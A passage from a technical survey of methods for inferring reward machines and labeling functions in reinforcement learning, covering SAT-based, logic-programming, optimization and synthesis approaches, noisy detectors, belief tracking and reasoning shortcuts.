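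Those experiments also replaced the SAT solver with a faster heuristic that lacks the guarantee. It builds the tree described above and merges pairs of machine states for as long as the result still fits the sample. This takes polynomial time but may miss the smallest machine. On four office tasks, the agent reached the optimal policy within 150,000 training steps, while two baselines reached about 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000. One of those baselines, an ordinary Q-learner, also received a list of the labels it had already encountered, so a lack of labels does not explain its lower reward. The list did not record the order of the labels or how many times each had occurred.

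### Inductive logic programming

In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) fit a subgoal automaton to the outcomes of traces instead of their rewards. Each trace is a goal trace (the agent delivered the coffee), a dead-end trace (it broke a decoration) or an incomplete trace (neither happened). The automaton is closely related to a reward machine and has one accepting and one rejecting state. It must accept the goal traces, reject the dead-end traces, and end the incomplete traces in some other state.

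The reward machine's transitions have logical formulas as conditions instead of single labels. For example, the machine moves from "no coffee yet" to "has coffee" when coffee ∧ ¬office is true. The formula "office" is true for 128 of the 256 possible labels, including many that the agent has never seen. A table with one entry per observed label would not define transitions for those unseen labels.

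The search uses ILASP, an inductive logic programming system that looks for a short logic program explaining a set of examples. ILASP receives general rules for how an automaton reads a trace, the observed traces with their outcomes, and a list of transition rules it may use. It returns a smallest set of transition rules that gives every trace the right outcome. The procedure begins with only an initial, an accepting and a rejecting state. When no set of rules works, it adds a state and tries again. It can also fix the order in which states are numbered, because four interchangeable states would otherwise give 24 versions of the same automaton that differ only in numbering.

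As in JIRP, learning starts again only when the agent meets a trace that the current automaton gets wrong. The automaton always has the fewest states that can account for all traces so far, within a preset limit on the number of edges between two states. The trained agents earned about as much reward as agents with a handcrafted automaton, but the search can be slow. Parac and colleagues ran the method on a harder task, in which the agent must touch colored balls in the right order, and added all conflicting traces from a round of training at once. ILASP timed out even though every label was correct.

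Furelos-Blanco and colleagues list the labeling function as an input to their algorithm, alongside the propositions. They are also unusually explicit in assuming that the labels seen during an episode are enough to determine whether it has ended and, if so, whether the agent reached the goal.

### Discrete optimization

Fitting the rewards is the wrong target when the agent sees only part of its environment. In the cookie domain from the previous section, a one-state machine reproduces every reward but stores nothing about the past. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) instead scores machines by how well they narrow down what comes next.

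For a machine state u and a label σ, let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that directly follow σ in the data when the machine is in u. A machine's score is the sum of log |N(u, σ)| over all steps of all traces, and lower is better. A step adds zero if N(u, σ) contains one label, and more as the set grows.

In the cookie domain, an agent in the hallway can stay there or enter the yellow, red or blue room, and in the red and blue rooms it may or may not see a cookie. A machine with one state has to allow all six labels, so its penalty is log 6 ≈ 1.79. A machine with a state for "no cookie anywhere" can exclude the two labels with a cookie in that state, which reduces the penalty to log 4 ≈ 1.39. The score therefore favors a machine that tracks whether the agent has pressed the button.

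The algorithm uses Tabu search, a standard local method. It starts from a random machine, scores every machine that differs from it in one transition, and moves to the best of these. It keeps a list of machines it has already used so that it doesn't return to them. On a million recorded transitions, the search took less than two and a half minutes with 62 parallel workers. The search doesn't use the rewards, which the algorithm fills in afterward as averages over the data. In the cookie domain and one of two other test environments, the resulting agents came close to the best possible reward, while four deep learning baselines made little progress. The baselines also received the labels, so the comparison isolates the machine's contribution.

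With unlimited data from an agent that keeps trying every action, a perfect machine (one that predicts as well as the entire history) is guaranteed the best possible score, if one exists within the limit on machine states, but other machines may score equally well. Toro Icarte and colleagues give an example in which an invisible force drags the agent down and a button switches it off. The agent should press the button and then fetch the cookie above it, so it needs to remember whether the force is on. The two propositions in the example concern only the button and the cookie. Pressing the button changes how likely each label is, but not which labels can follow which, so remembering whether the force is on doesn't improve the score.

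They write that the method will "only take" the propositions and a labeling function as input, which understates how much those two inputs determine. But they add that defining suitable detectors could be challenging in a new environment, and they suggest automating that step in future work.

### Program synthesis, and how far DeepSynth gets its own labels

*DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to working without supplied labels. Its main test is the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a character has to climb ladders, cross a rope, jump over a skull and pick up a key before it can open a door. The game gives 100 points for the key, 300 for the door and none for the other steps.

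The agent sees only pixels. Hasanbeig and colleagues assume that an existing image segmentation program divides the screen into objects. A fixed rule then produces the labels. For example, the label is {rope} if the character's pixels overlap with the rope's in any of the last four frames. The names are arbitrary, and "object 1" and "object 2" would work just as well. Nobody has to specify which objects matter, and the set of labels in the automaton grows as the character touches new objects.

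DeepSynth does not need names or a list of important places, but it still needs good segmentation, and someone had to decide that touching is the relation that counts. That choice suits a game about ladders, ropes and keys. If the reward had depended on jumping while the skull was moving left, no label would have recorded it. Hasanbeig and colleagues state the sufficiency condition when they ask for enough objects to guide the agent to the task. In their Minecraft-style crafting tasks, they assume a known vocabulary of six propositions, such as "wood" and "iron".

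The synthesis step uses a SAT solver to find the smallest automaton that accepts the observed traces, again trying one state, then two, and so on. To keep long traces manageable, it cuts them into overlapping windows of three labels and discards duplicates. For example, five empty labels followed by {rope} give four windows, only two of them distinct. Because the traces include only sequences that occurred, an automaton that accepts everything would fit them all. A further check therefore removes any automaton that allows two consecutive labels that never occurred in that order.

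This step doesn't use rewards. The automaton records the orders in which the character can touch objects, and ordinary reinforcement learning then learns which of these orders earn rewards. In 17 of 22 benchmarks the automaton had as many states as the true task required, and in the other five, all crafting tasks, it had more. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent learned to open the door far sooner than agents using earlier methods. It also received a small bonus for each kind of object it touched for the first time in an episode, and a version with the same labels and automaton but no bonus never scored.

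### Learning by asking, and learning formulas

All of these algorithms learn from whatever traces the agent produces, whereas an active learner chooses its own queries. The classic active learning algorithm is L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It uses membership queries to check whether a sequence belongs to the target behavior, and equivalence queries to check whether a proposed automaton is right. If the automaton is wrong, the equivalence query returns a counterexample. When the answers are correct, L\* finds the smallest automaton using a polynomial number of queries. Parac and colleagues cite Gaon and Brafman's 2020 work as an example of active learning for reward machines.

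In an environment, the agent has to answer the queries itself. For a membership query, it must find a route that produces the requested labels and see what reward it gets. Some of these queries can't be answered. For example, no route in the office produces {coffee} directly followed by {office}. For an equivalence query, the agent can only keep acting and treat a long run without a counterexample as a "yes". Hasanbeig and colleagues rejected L\* because nothing in their setting could serve as the oracle. Active learning also depends more on labels than the other methods, since the agent needs them to plan its experiments as well as to record the results.

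Inferring LTL formulas from demonstrations relies on the same assumption. The data are traces of someone doing the task well, sometimes with traces of failures, and the algorithm looks for a short formula that is true of the demonstrations and false of the failures. Suppose episodes 1 and 3 are the demonstrations. F (coffee ∧ F office) is true of both, but so is F office. Adding episodes 2 and 4 as failures eliminates F office but not F coffee, which is shorter than the correct formula and separates the four episodes just as well. A failed episode in which the agent gets coffee but never delivers it would eliminate F coffee. A wrong or missing label can make this search return the wrong formula, just as it can make the search for a reward machine return the wrong machine.

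| Method | Source | Data | Assumed about labels | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solving with counterexamples | *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* | Traces with a reward for every step | Correct labeling function; some machine over its propositions encodes the reward | Optimal policy with probability 1 if episodes can be long enough |
| State merging | The same | The same | The same | A consistent machine in polynomial time, perhaps not the smallest |
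| Inductive logic programming | Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | Traces marked as goal, dead end or incomplete | Correct labeling function; traces determine the outcome | Fewest states for the traces seen so far, within a limit on edges |
| Discrete optimization | Toro Icarte and colleagues | Traces from a partly visible environment | Correct labeling function; a perfect machine exists for it | Perfect machines have the lowest cost in the limit, but others may tie |
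| Program synthesis | Hasanbeig and colleagues | Traces without rewards | Segmented objects and a fixed overlap rule, or a known vocabulary | Smallest automaton that fits the traces under the chosen settings |
| Active learning with L\* | Angluin | Answers to queries | Correct labels, and an agent that can produce requested ones | Smallest automaton if every answer is correct |

### Why the labels are assumed

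In the 2022 journal version of their reward machines article, Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledged that all these methods assume correct labels and that how to learn the machine and the labeling function together "remains unknown". Writing in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026, Parac and colleagues still attributed the assumption to most methods. They sort the methods that assume noise-free labels into much the same families as the table does and note that none can handle wrong labels. The change from "all" to "most" reflects a few newer methods that tolerate label errors, including their own, though theirs still starts from a given vocabulary.

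One reason for assuming the labels is that they turn a trace into a string over a known, finite alphabet, and computer scientists have studied how to find a small automaton that fits a set of strings for decades. Gold's hardness result, Angluin's queries, state merging and SAT encodings all carry over with small changes. Without labels, the input would be a sequence of grid squares or camera images, and none of these tools would apply directly. But every additional proposition doubles the number of possible labels, and Toro Icarte and colleagues warn that their search may become impractical as the vocabulary grows. Designers therefore have a reason to keep the vocabulary short, which makes it more likely to leave out something the reward depends on.

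Detectors also take almost no work to write in a simulator. In the office environment, the labeling function looks up the agent's position in a short list of coordinates. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue more generally for showing agents the structure of their rewards. Agents don't perceive rewards in nature, so someone has to program them. A program that rewards coffee deliveries has to test whether the agent is at the coffee machine, and that test can also serve as a detector.

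This argument is convincing for a reward machine that a designer writes down. It is weaker for inference, because whoever wrote that program also knows that the coffee comes before the office and does not need to infer it. Assuming known labels and an unknown machine suits a narrower situation, such as a robot with reliable location sensors whose owner scores each delivery without explaining the score. Reliable detection can also be hard to achieve. Parac and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 1,000 random episodes to detect the events in the office gridworld. The office detector had an average F1 score of 0.72, where 1 means no missed or false detections.

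Later papers then inherit the detectors by reusing benchmarks. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the office environment in 2018 and released code for their environments. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (JIRP), Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, and Parac and colleagues all test on versions of it with much the same events. DeepSynth and JIRP both borrow a crafting environment from a 2017 paper on another subject. Reusing an environment makes results comparable, provided the labels stay the same. But these vocabularies were designed to fit their tasks. The standard office tasks are to deliver coffee, to deliver coffee and mail, and to visit A, B, C and D in order, and the vocabulary has a proposition for each item and location. The experiments are good evidence that the algorithms can find a machine when the vocabulary is right, but they provide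 very little evidence about what happens when someone picks the vocabulary without knowing the task.

The most serious reason is that rewards alone don't determine the labels. Suppose an algorithm could choose both the machine and the labeling function, given the squares and rewards of the four episodes. It could keep the two-state machine and make "coffee" true only at (3, 6), in the whole column x = 3, or on the step from (3, 6) back to (4, 6), when the agent leaves the coffee machine. All three choices predict every reward in the sample; the column works because (3, 6) is the only square in it that the agent visited. But if the agent went down to (4, 5), sidestepped to (3, 5), came back and entered the office, labeling the whole column would wrongly predict a reward of 1.

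More exploration would expose the column but still leave some freedom in choosing the propositions. As the previous section showed, rewards can't determine the propositions' names, nor can preferring machines with few states determine how finely the propositions divide the office.

Still, inference with known labels is underdetermined too. Two machines of the same size fitted the first three episodes, and researchers handle such ambiguity by preferring small machines and collecting more data. Propositions have no equally standard measure of simplicity, but a method can adopt one, as Krug and Neider did when they allowed only boxes in the state space and left the solver to place them. The ambiguity is a reason to restrict the labeling function, which is a much weaker assumption than having the whole function in advance.

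## When the labels are sometimes wrong

A robot in a real office would get its labels from a camera or some other detector, and detectors make mistakes. Suppose the vocabulary is still sufficient and the agent still receives a label at every step, but some labels are false. Even a very accurate detector then leaves the agent much less certain than the detector's accuracy suggests.

### Rare events and a 99% accurate detector

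Parac and colleagues work through a version of the office with two coffee squares among its 108. The coffee detector has a sensitivity of 99%, meaning that it fires on 99% of visits to a coffee square. Its specificity is also 99%, so it stays silent on 99% of visits to other squares. Now suppose the agent visits every square 100 times. The 200 visits to coffee squares produce 198 detections, and the 10,600 visits to other squares produce 106 false ones. Only 198 of the 304 detections are correct, or about 65%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

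P(coffee | detection) = (0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.651.

The absence of a detection is far more informative, since it leaves a probability of only 0.0002 that the agent is at a coffee square. An office detector with the same error rates does worse because the office occupies a single square. When it reports a detection, the probability that the agent is in the office is 48%, so an agent that accepted only labels with a probability of at least 50% would ignore every office detection.

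These figures depend on where the agent spends its time. An agent that has learned to walk straight to the coffee machine is there on far more than 2 of every 108 steps, so a larger share of its detections is correct. Parac and colleagues estimate the base rates from how often each proposition occurs in the environment.

### How one error persists

The simplest way to use a detector is to treat its output as the true label. Suppose it reports coffee while the agent is in an empty corridor. The reward machine moves from u₀ (no coffee yet) to u₁ (has coffee), and no label moves it back. The agent walks to the office and earns nothing. The machine state stays wrong for the rest of the episode, even if every later label is correct. A missed detection does less harm here, because the reward machine stays in u₀ and the agent can visit the coffee machine again.

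Long episodes make a false detection very likely. If errors at different steps are independent, an agent that takes 100 steps away from the coffee squares has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one false coffee label. For 500 steps, the limit Parac and colleagues set for this task, the chance is over 99%.

### True rewards and estimated labels

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) separates the labels that define the task from the labels the agent can see. The ground-truth labeling function and a known reward machine determine the rewards. The agent can't access that function, so it uses a detector, which may be a sensor, a classifier or a large pretrained network. The agent receives the true rewards during training but not afterward.

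They prove that this problem is equivalent to one in which the agent must act without seeing the machine state. The choice of detector doesn't affect which behavior is optimal, because the detector's output is computed from observations and actions that the agent already has. A good detector only makes the optimal behavior easier to learn. Hiding the true labels doesn't change the optimal behavior if the agent can see the full state of the environment, but it can if part of the state is hidden, such as a traffic light behind a car.

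Li and colleagues use the running example of a robot that must dig up gold and carry it to a depot. Some squares contain iron pyrite, which the robot can't reliably tell from gold. The robot has a fixed probability of each square yielding gold, including 0.6 for one that contains pyrite. Li and colleagues compare three ways of tracking the machine state.

The naive tracker rounds each proposition to its more likely truth value and updates the machine as if that value were certain. After the robot digs at the square with a 0.6 probability of gold, the tracker records that the robot has gold.

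Independent belief updating keeps a probability b(u) for every machine state u. After each step, it computes

b′(u) = Σ b(v) · P(σ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a machine state v and a label σ with δᵤ(v, σ) = u, and P(σ) is the probability that the detector assigns to σ. In the coffee example, a single detection moves about 65% of the probability to u₁ and leaves 35% in u₀.

Temporal dependency modeling skips the individual labels and predicts the machine state directly from the whole history, usually with a recurrent neural network. The small mining grid uses a simple rule instead of a network: the robot updates its belief only the first time it digs at a square.

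### Three looks at the same square

That rule is needed because independent belief updating treats repeated checks of the same fact as separate chances for it to be true. Suppose the robot digs three times at a square to which it assigns a 0.3 probability of containing gold. The tracker's probability that the robot has gold rises from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 and then to 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. But either every dig at that square yields gold or none does, so the probability should stay at 0.3.

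The coffee detector shows the same problem. Parac and colleagues calculate what happens if the agent stays on one square and gets the same detection three times. The table compares their figures with those from Bayes' rule under two assumptions about the errors.

| Detections in a row at one square | Independent belief updating | Bayes' rule, if an error would simply repeat | Bayes' rule, if errors are independent |
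|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 88% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 96% | 65% | over 99.9% |

Independent belief updating is wrong after the first look under both assumptions. If a reflection on the wall causes the same false detection every time, looking again provides no new information. If each reading has its own random error, the tracker gives a second detection much too little weight. Its formula would be right only if coffee had a 65% chance of being at the square at each step, independently of earlier steps.

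The tracker also can't correct an earlier mistake. Suppose the detector fires once and then stays silent at the same square. If the errors are independent, the two readings cancel out, and the probability of coffee returns to its starting value of 2/108, or about 2%. The tracker still gives 65% for u₁, because the machine has no transition from u₁ to u₀. Li and colleagues use a similar example to prove that, in some partially observable environments, no choice of label probabilities makes independent belief updating correct. The naive tracker has the same limitation. Temporal dependency modeling can represent the correct belief in every case, although a network still has to learn it.

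### What agents do with a bad tracker

An agent trained on a faulty estimate can learn to exploit the fault. In the mining grid, the naive agent typically dug at the pyrite square and went straight to the depot. The agent with independent belief updating dug at the same squares repeatedly, which raised its estimate without producing more gold. The agent with temporal dependency modeling dug at several different squares, which is the sensible way to handle the uncertainty.

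Li and colleagues found similar behavior in two larger grid environments with image observations. In the first, a car must drive through an intersection to collect a package and then return home, with a delayed penalty for running a red light. Its camera faces forward, so it can't see the light when it reverses. The light is red less than half the time, so the naive tracker always infers that a car in reverse has not run a red light. The agent learned to reverse through the intersection regardless of the light's color. In the second, a household robot must make sure that three kitchen chores are done, and each has a one-third chance of being done at the start. While the robot waits outside the kitchen, independent belief updating estimates the chance that a given chore is done as 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps, or 98% after ten. The robot wandered around outside and never entered the kitchen.

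Each of these trackers worked in the other environment. The naive tracker treated every chore as undone, which was often wrong but sent the robot into the kitchen, where it could see which chores were done. In a third test, a simulated robot car had to touch a pillar of a named color, and all three trackers led to good policies. The detector's output was least certain at the edge of the pillar's range, which the agent could avoid by driving closer. Temporal dependency modeling performed almost as well as an agent with the true labels in every environment. A recurrent network that received no information about the reward machine made little progress in any of them.

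The best tracker also needs the most supervision. To train its network, Li and colleagues collected 2,000 episodes of random behavior in each of the three larger environments and recorded the true machine state at every step, which requires the true labels. A different reward machine would need a new network. The other two trackers need only a detector for each proposition, which can come from elsewhere and serve many tasks. But in the main experiments, Li and colleagues also trained those detectors on true labels to make the comparison fair.

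They also tried GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, as a detector, without training it on the task. They drew the traffic grid as a picture and asked the model for a one-word answer naming the color of the car's cell. On 100 recorded episodes, the naive and independent trackers estimated the machine state nearly as well with GPT-4o as with the trained detector, and much better than with an untrained network. The experiment didn't train an agent on the model's answers, and naming the color of a grid cell is an easy visual task. Still, the result shows that a general-purpose model can replace the labeled training data for a detector, although someone still has to decide which question to ask it.

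An earlier experiment by the same group shows that the pattern of errors can matter more than their size. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) gradually increased the error in the mining robot's gold estimates, either by spreading it fairly evenly over the squares or by making a single worthless square look more and more like gold. Rounding to the more likely value worked well as long as every square stayed on the correct side of 50%, and failed as soon as one square crossed it. Independent belief updating did poorly overall, while a tracker that counted each square only once was much more robust.

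### Re-estimating the labels while learning the machine

An agent that can recognize a square when it returns can combine its readings of that square. Verginis and colleagues use this to correct the labels while inferring an unknown reward machine. For every square and proposition, the agent stores a probability q that the proposition is true there. Let O₁ be the probability of a detection if the proposition is true and O₀ the probability of a detection if it is false. After a detection, the new value is

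q′ = q·O₁ / (q·O₁ + (1 − q)·O₀),

and after a silent reading, 1 − O₁ and 1 − O₀ replace O₁ and O₀. This is the calculation behind the last column of the table above, so it assumes independent errors.

The algorithm keeps two copies of this map of probabilities. It updates one after every step and uses the other to label the traces. A SAT solver then finds the smallest machine that fits the labeled traces, as in the noise-free method that the algorithm extends. When the two copies differ by more than a small threshold, the algorithm replaces the older copy with the newer one. It then discards the machine, the stored traces and everything the agent has learned about the value of its actions, because they all relied on the old labels.

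Verginis and colleagues prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if two conditions hold. Episodes must be long enough, with the same extremely large bound as in the noise-free method, and the estimated labels must become exactly right after a finite number of episodes. The second condition assumes that the hardest part of the problem gets solved, but it is plausible if the errors are independent and O₁ differs from O₀.

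It doesn't matter whether the detector is more likely to fire when the proposition is true or when it is false. In one experiment, the detector was always wrong, and the algorithm used this error rate, so it treated each detection as proof that the proposition was false. The median run, in an office task with coffee, mail and an obstacle, converged after 776,000 training steps, the same as with a perfect detector. Training was no slower (738,000 steps) with detectors whose probabilities of firing lay between 0.4 and 0.6, even though each of their readings carried almost no information. The label estimates settled within a few episodes, while learning the policy took hundreds of thousands of steps.

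Verginis and colleagues tested the updates in 75 floor plans of real houses, where the task was to visit a bedroom or office and then the kitchen. With updates, the median run converged after 40,000 to 49,000 steps, depending on the detector. With random initial labels and no updates, it took about 190,000 steps, and they left out 12 floor plans because the search for a machine took too long. On a harder task, the version without updates inferred no machine. These tests favor the method because the simulated detectors had exactly the error rates that the algorithm assumed.

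Whether a wrong label prevents inference depends on the task. A false obstacle label next to the office can leave no reward machine that fits the rewards, as the false office label did earlier. But suppose the task is to bring coffee or water, and the detector reports coffee at the water square. A reward machine for bringing coffee then predicts every reward correctly, so the mistake can't be detected from the data.

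### Learning from uncertain traces

Prob-IRM, by Parac and colleagues, lets the inferred machine contradict some of the data and leaves the detector's error rates and base rates as they are. It builds on the inductive logic programming method described earlier. That method must explain every trace, so it treats each false label as a fact about the task. The first version of Prob-IRM, from 2024, stored action values in tables and worked only in discrete environments. The 2026 version uses neural networks.

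1. **Record probabilities.** At each step, the agent stores the probability of every proposition given the detector's output, such as 0.65 for coffee. It also learns for certain whether the episode ended in success, in failure or without a result.
2. **Sample traces.** The method turns each uncertain trace into ten definite ones by drawing every proposition at random with its stored probability. It then deletes empty labels and consecutive repeats. Suppose the agent delivers coffee, and the coffee and office detections each have a probability of 0.8. If other false labels are negligible, 64% of the samples are {coffee}, {office}. Another 16% contain only {office}, 16% contain only {coffee}, and 4% are empty.
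3. **Weight the examples.** Each distinct sample becomes an example with a penalty for getting it wrong. The penalty grows with the number of times the sample occurred, and a correction for class size prevents common outcomes from swamping rare ones. The solver, ILASP, looks for the machine with the lowest sum of rule length and penalties, so it can sacrifice a rare sample if explaining it would require extra rules.
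4. **Add examples from the previous machine.** A trained agent repeats the same few routes, so its recent traces contain little variety. The method therefore generates more examples from the machine it already has and gives them a quarter of the normal weight.
5. **Act on a belief.** The agent tracks the machine state by independent belief updating and passes the probabilities to its policy. It also receives small extra rewards when the probability shifts toward machine states closer to success.
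6. **Test the machine.** At the end of each episode, the method takes the probability p that the belief assigns to the actual outcome and computes −log p. If the average since the last update exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical p below about 55%, ILASP searches again. The new machine replaces the old one only if it has a better score.

The experiments use three office tasks and three tasks in which the agent must touch moving colored balls in the right order. In most of them, only the detector for the first required event is noisy. A "sensor confidence" of 80% means that a proposition is true 80% of the time when its detector fires. Only two of the 108 squares have coffee, so the coffee detector needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5% to reach 80% confidence.

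Prob-IRM solved nearly all of these tasks about as well as an agent with a correct handmade reward machine, though it took longer to learn. Its performance dropped only on the task of visiting A, B, C and D in order at 80% confidence, because of one difficult set of maps. The method it builds on, which doesn't account for noise, did well in the office with perfect labels but much worse with noisy ones, and it failed to converge on the four-location task. A recurrent network without a reward machine never reliably solved the office tasks.

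One comparison tested whether a fixed threshold could replace the belief. With all detectors at 80% confidence, accepting every label with probability above 0.7 worked well. Raising the threshold to 0.9 rejected every detection, so the method had nothing to learn from. Choosing a threshold that works therefore requires knowing roughly how reliable the detections are.

The method's main limit is task length. With 80% confidence, agents did well when they had to visit up to three locations in order, but performance began to fall at four and collapsed at five. Parac and colleagues explain that learning needs enough successful traces without errors, and that these become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. If each required detection is right with a probability of 0.8, all of them are right in 51% of traces with three events, 41% with four and 33% with five. ILASP's search also took a larger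 share of the running time, rising from less than 0.01% on the coffee task to an average of 27% on the four-location task at 80% confidence.

Because the solver may ignore examples, the method is not guaranteed to converge, unlike its noise-free predecessor. Parac and colleagues construct a case in which the method alternates forever between two machines, although they consider this unlikely in practice. Updating beliefs independently still causes double counting, but they report that this had little effect in their experiments.

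When all the relevant detectors in the coffee task were noisy, the agent with the learned machine did better than the agent with the correct one. With the correct machine, small probabilities of false coffee and office labels added up over an episode until the belief wrongly indicated success, which ended the episode early. The learned machine slowed this build-up. This helped performance but made the machine harder to interpret, because part of its structure compensated for the detectors' errors instead of describing the task.

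### Random and systematic errors

All of these methods work best when errors are random. If a coffee detector fires by mistake on 1% of visits to an empty square, an agent that keeps a record for each square will soon learn the right label from the other 99%. But if a detector for regular coffee fires every time the agent visits the decaf machine, more visits make the agent more confident in its mistake. With the error rates from the first example, the updating rule of Verginis and colleagues would reach over 99.9% confidence in the wrong label after three visits.

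A detector like this gives wrong labels for the task's proposition, "regular coffee", because it computes a different one, "coffee of any kind", which it labels without error. Its output is a fixed function of the agent's transitions, so it meets the definition of a labeling function.

If only regular coffee earns a reward, the data will contain identical traces with different outcomes. Prob-IRM would treat these as noise, keeping the example with the larger penalty and giving up the other. The average error might stay high, but ordinary noise can cause that too. Sorting the failed predictions by location would help distinguish the two, because random errors would be scattered across the office, while systematic ones would all involve the decaf machine. This check wouldn't work if decaf earned the same reward, because every prediction would be correct and the only mistake would be the word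 "regular" in the reward machine.

Whether a detector's errors are random or systematic also affects what an observer can conclude from an agent's behavior. An agent with a randomly faulty detector accepts decaf on some visits and walks past it on others, which looks like a mistake. If the detector is systematically wrong, the agent accepts decaf every time, as would an agent that wanted any kind of coffee. The naive robot that dug up pyrite and carried it to the depot likewise acted as if pyrite counted. Li and colleagues can call this an error because they defined the task and know that only gold counts.

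The methods differ in what they need to know in advance, as the table shows.

| Method | Reward machine | Detector errors | Other true information used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive tracker and independent belief updating (Li and colleagues) | Given | The detector supplies labels or probabilities | Rewards |
| Temporal dependency modeling (Li and colleagues) | Given | The network learns to allow for them | Rewards and machine states |
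| Verginis and colleagues | Inferred | Known error rates | Rewards |
| Parac and colleagues | Inferred | Known error rates and base rates | The outcome of each episode |

Every method in the table starts from a vocabulary someone has chosen. Each assumes that every proposition has a correct truth value at every step and that the true labels would be sufficient for the task. None can add a proposition, so none could repair a vocabulary that lacks "regular".

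## Learning the labels from rewards or examples

The methods in the previous section all start from a detector. Without one, an agent may receive camera images and rewards, and have its task as a reward machine over "pickaxe", "lava" and "door", but not know what a pickaxe looks like. Some methods use the rewards, which contain some evidence about which images these propositions refer to. Others use labeled examples or what a language model has already learned about the words.

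### Training the labels through a known machine

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, study this problem in a small grid inspired by the video game Minecraft, with a pickaxe, lava, a door and a gem. Exactly one of five propositions is true on each square, one for each of these items and one for an empty cell. In one task the agent must visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order, so lava is a destination, not a hazard. The machine for this task has eight states, one for each set of targets the agent may already have visited.

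A neural network g with adjustable parameters θ takes the place of the labeling function. It reads the environment state sₜ and returns a probability for each of the five propositions. The machine becomes a set of matrices. For each proposition i, the matrix Mᵢ has a 1 wherever that proposition moves the machine from the row's state to the column's state. The matrix R assigns a reward to each machine state (in this version, rewards belong to machine states and not to transitions). After every step the program computes

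pₜ = g(sₜ; θ)

qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ(i) · qₜ₋₁ Mᵢ

rₜ = qₜ R

where qₜ holds the probabilities of the machine states and rₜ the probabilities of the possible rewards. The middle line is the same calculation as independent belief updating, so it double-counts uncertain labels in the same way. The difference is that θ can change. Every operation is differentiable, so training can measure the error in the predicted rewards and pass it back through the matrices to the network. The error measure is cross-entropy, which sums −log of the probability that the model gave to each reward that actually occurred.

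Suppose an untrained network gives every proposition a probability of 0.2, and the agent's first move takes it to the pickaxe. Three of the five propositions are targets, so the machine predicts with probability 0.6 that the agent has now visited one target. The reward confirms this, so the loss is −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51. Training then raises the probabilities of "pickaxe", "lava" and "door" for this square by equal amounts, because all three explain the reward equally well. If the agent then goes to the door and the reward rises again, the network also learns that the two squares need different target labels.

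This works only if the reward changes at each target. Umili and colleagues point out that with a single reward at the end, a successful episode would show only that the last square was one of the three targets. They therefore add intermediate rewards that depend on how far the machine is from its final state, so the eight machine states fall into four reward levels.

The agent learns its policy at the same time, using qₜ as its record of progress, and the program retrains the labeling network every 120 episodes. The experiments cover eight tasks, with the agent observing either its coordinates or a 64 by 64 pixel image of the grid. With both kinds of observation, its rewards fell between those of a recurrent network without a machine and those of an agent with the true labels, and were generally much closer to the latter. With coordinates, it earned almost as much as the agent with the true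 labels.

The person who programmed the rewards determines what the propositions mean. The network learns the reward program's test for a pickaxe from the resulting rewards, so it can learn only distinctions that affect the reward.

### Wrong labels that predict every reward

A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of propositions to states that still predicts every reward correctly. Umili and colleagues formalize it as a non-identity mapping α from propositions to propositions. The machine receives α(p) wherever the true label is p, and its rewards still match the data. Some shortcuts exist only because the data are incomplete. For example, if the agent has never visited the gem, a network that labels it "door" fits every episode, but a single visit would expose the error. Umili and colleagues call shortcuts unremovable if they remain even when the data contain every possible sequence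 of labels.

In the three-target task, 24 assignments predict every reward. Each target must map to a target, since reaching it raises the reward. Two different targets can't map to the same one, since visiting both raises the reward twice. That leaves 3! = 6 ways to map the targets. The gem and the empty cell never affect the reward, so each can map to either one. This gives 2² = 4 possibilities for each mapping of the targets, or 6 × 4 = 24 assignments in total.

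Umili and colleagues also report 24 mappings for this task. Their formula counts every mapping that fits, including the intended one, so 23 of the 24 are wrong. Applying the same reasoning by hand, with five propositions in each case, gives their counts for all eight tasks.

| Task | Remaining freedom | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a and b | a and b can swap; the other three each map to any of the three | 2 × 3³ = 54 |
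| Visit a, b and c | The targets can permute; the other two each map to either | 6 × 2² = 24 |
| Visit a, then b | The other three each map to any of the three | 3³ = 27 |
| Visit a, then b; visit c at any time | The other two each map to either | 2² = 4 |
| Visit a and b; avoid c | a and b can swap; the other two each map to either | 2 × 2² = 8 |
| Visit a and b; avoid c and d | a and b can swap; c and d each map to either | 2 × 2² = 8 |
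| Visit a, then b; avoid c | The other two each map to either | 2² = 4 |
| Visit a, then b; avoid c and d | c and d each map to either | 2² = 4 |

When a task requires reaching targets in a particular order, that order distinguishes the targets from one another, and a prohibition distinguishes forbidden propositions from neutral ones. More complicated tasks therefore tend to leave less ambiguity about their labels.

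A program can find unremovable shortcuts by testing each of the 5⁵ = 3,125 mappings for logical equivalence with the original task, but this took about seven minutes per task. Umili and colleagues use a faster search that starts with all the mappings, compares the rewards for every sequence of length one, then for longer sequences, and discards a mapping at its first error. In the three-target task, sequences of length one reduce the 3,125 mappings to 108. Sequences of length two rule out any mapping that merges two targets, which leaves the final 24.

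Sequences can grow forever, so the search stops extending one when the machine can no longer leave its current state under either the true or the altered labels. It also skips any added proposition that changes neither machine state. When no sequences remain to extend, it returns the surviving mappings. The search took less than a second on average.

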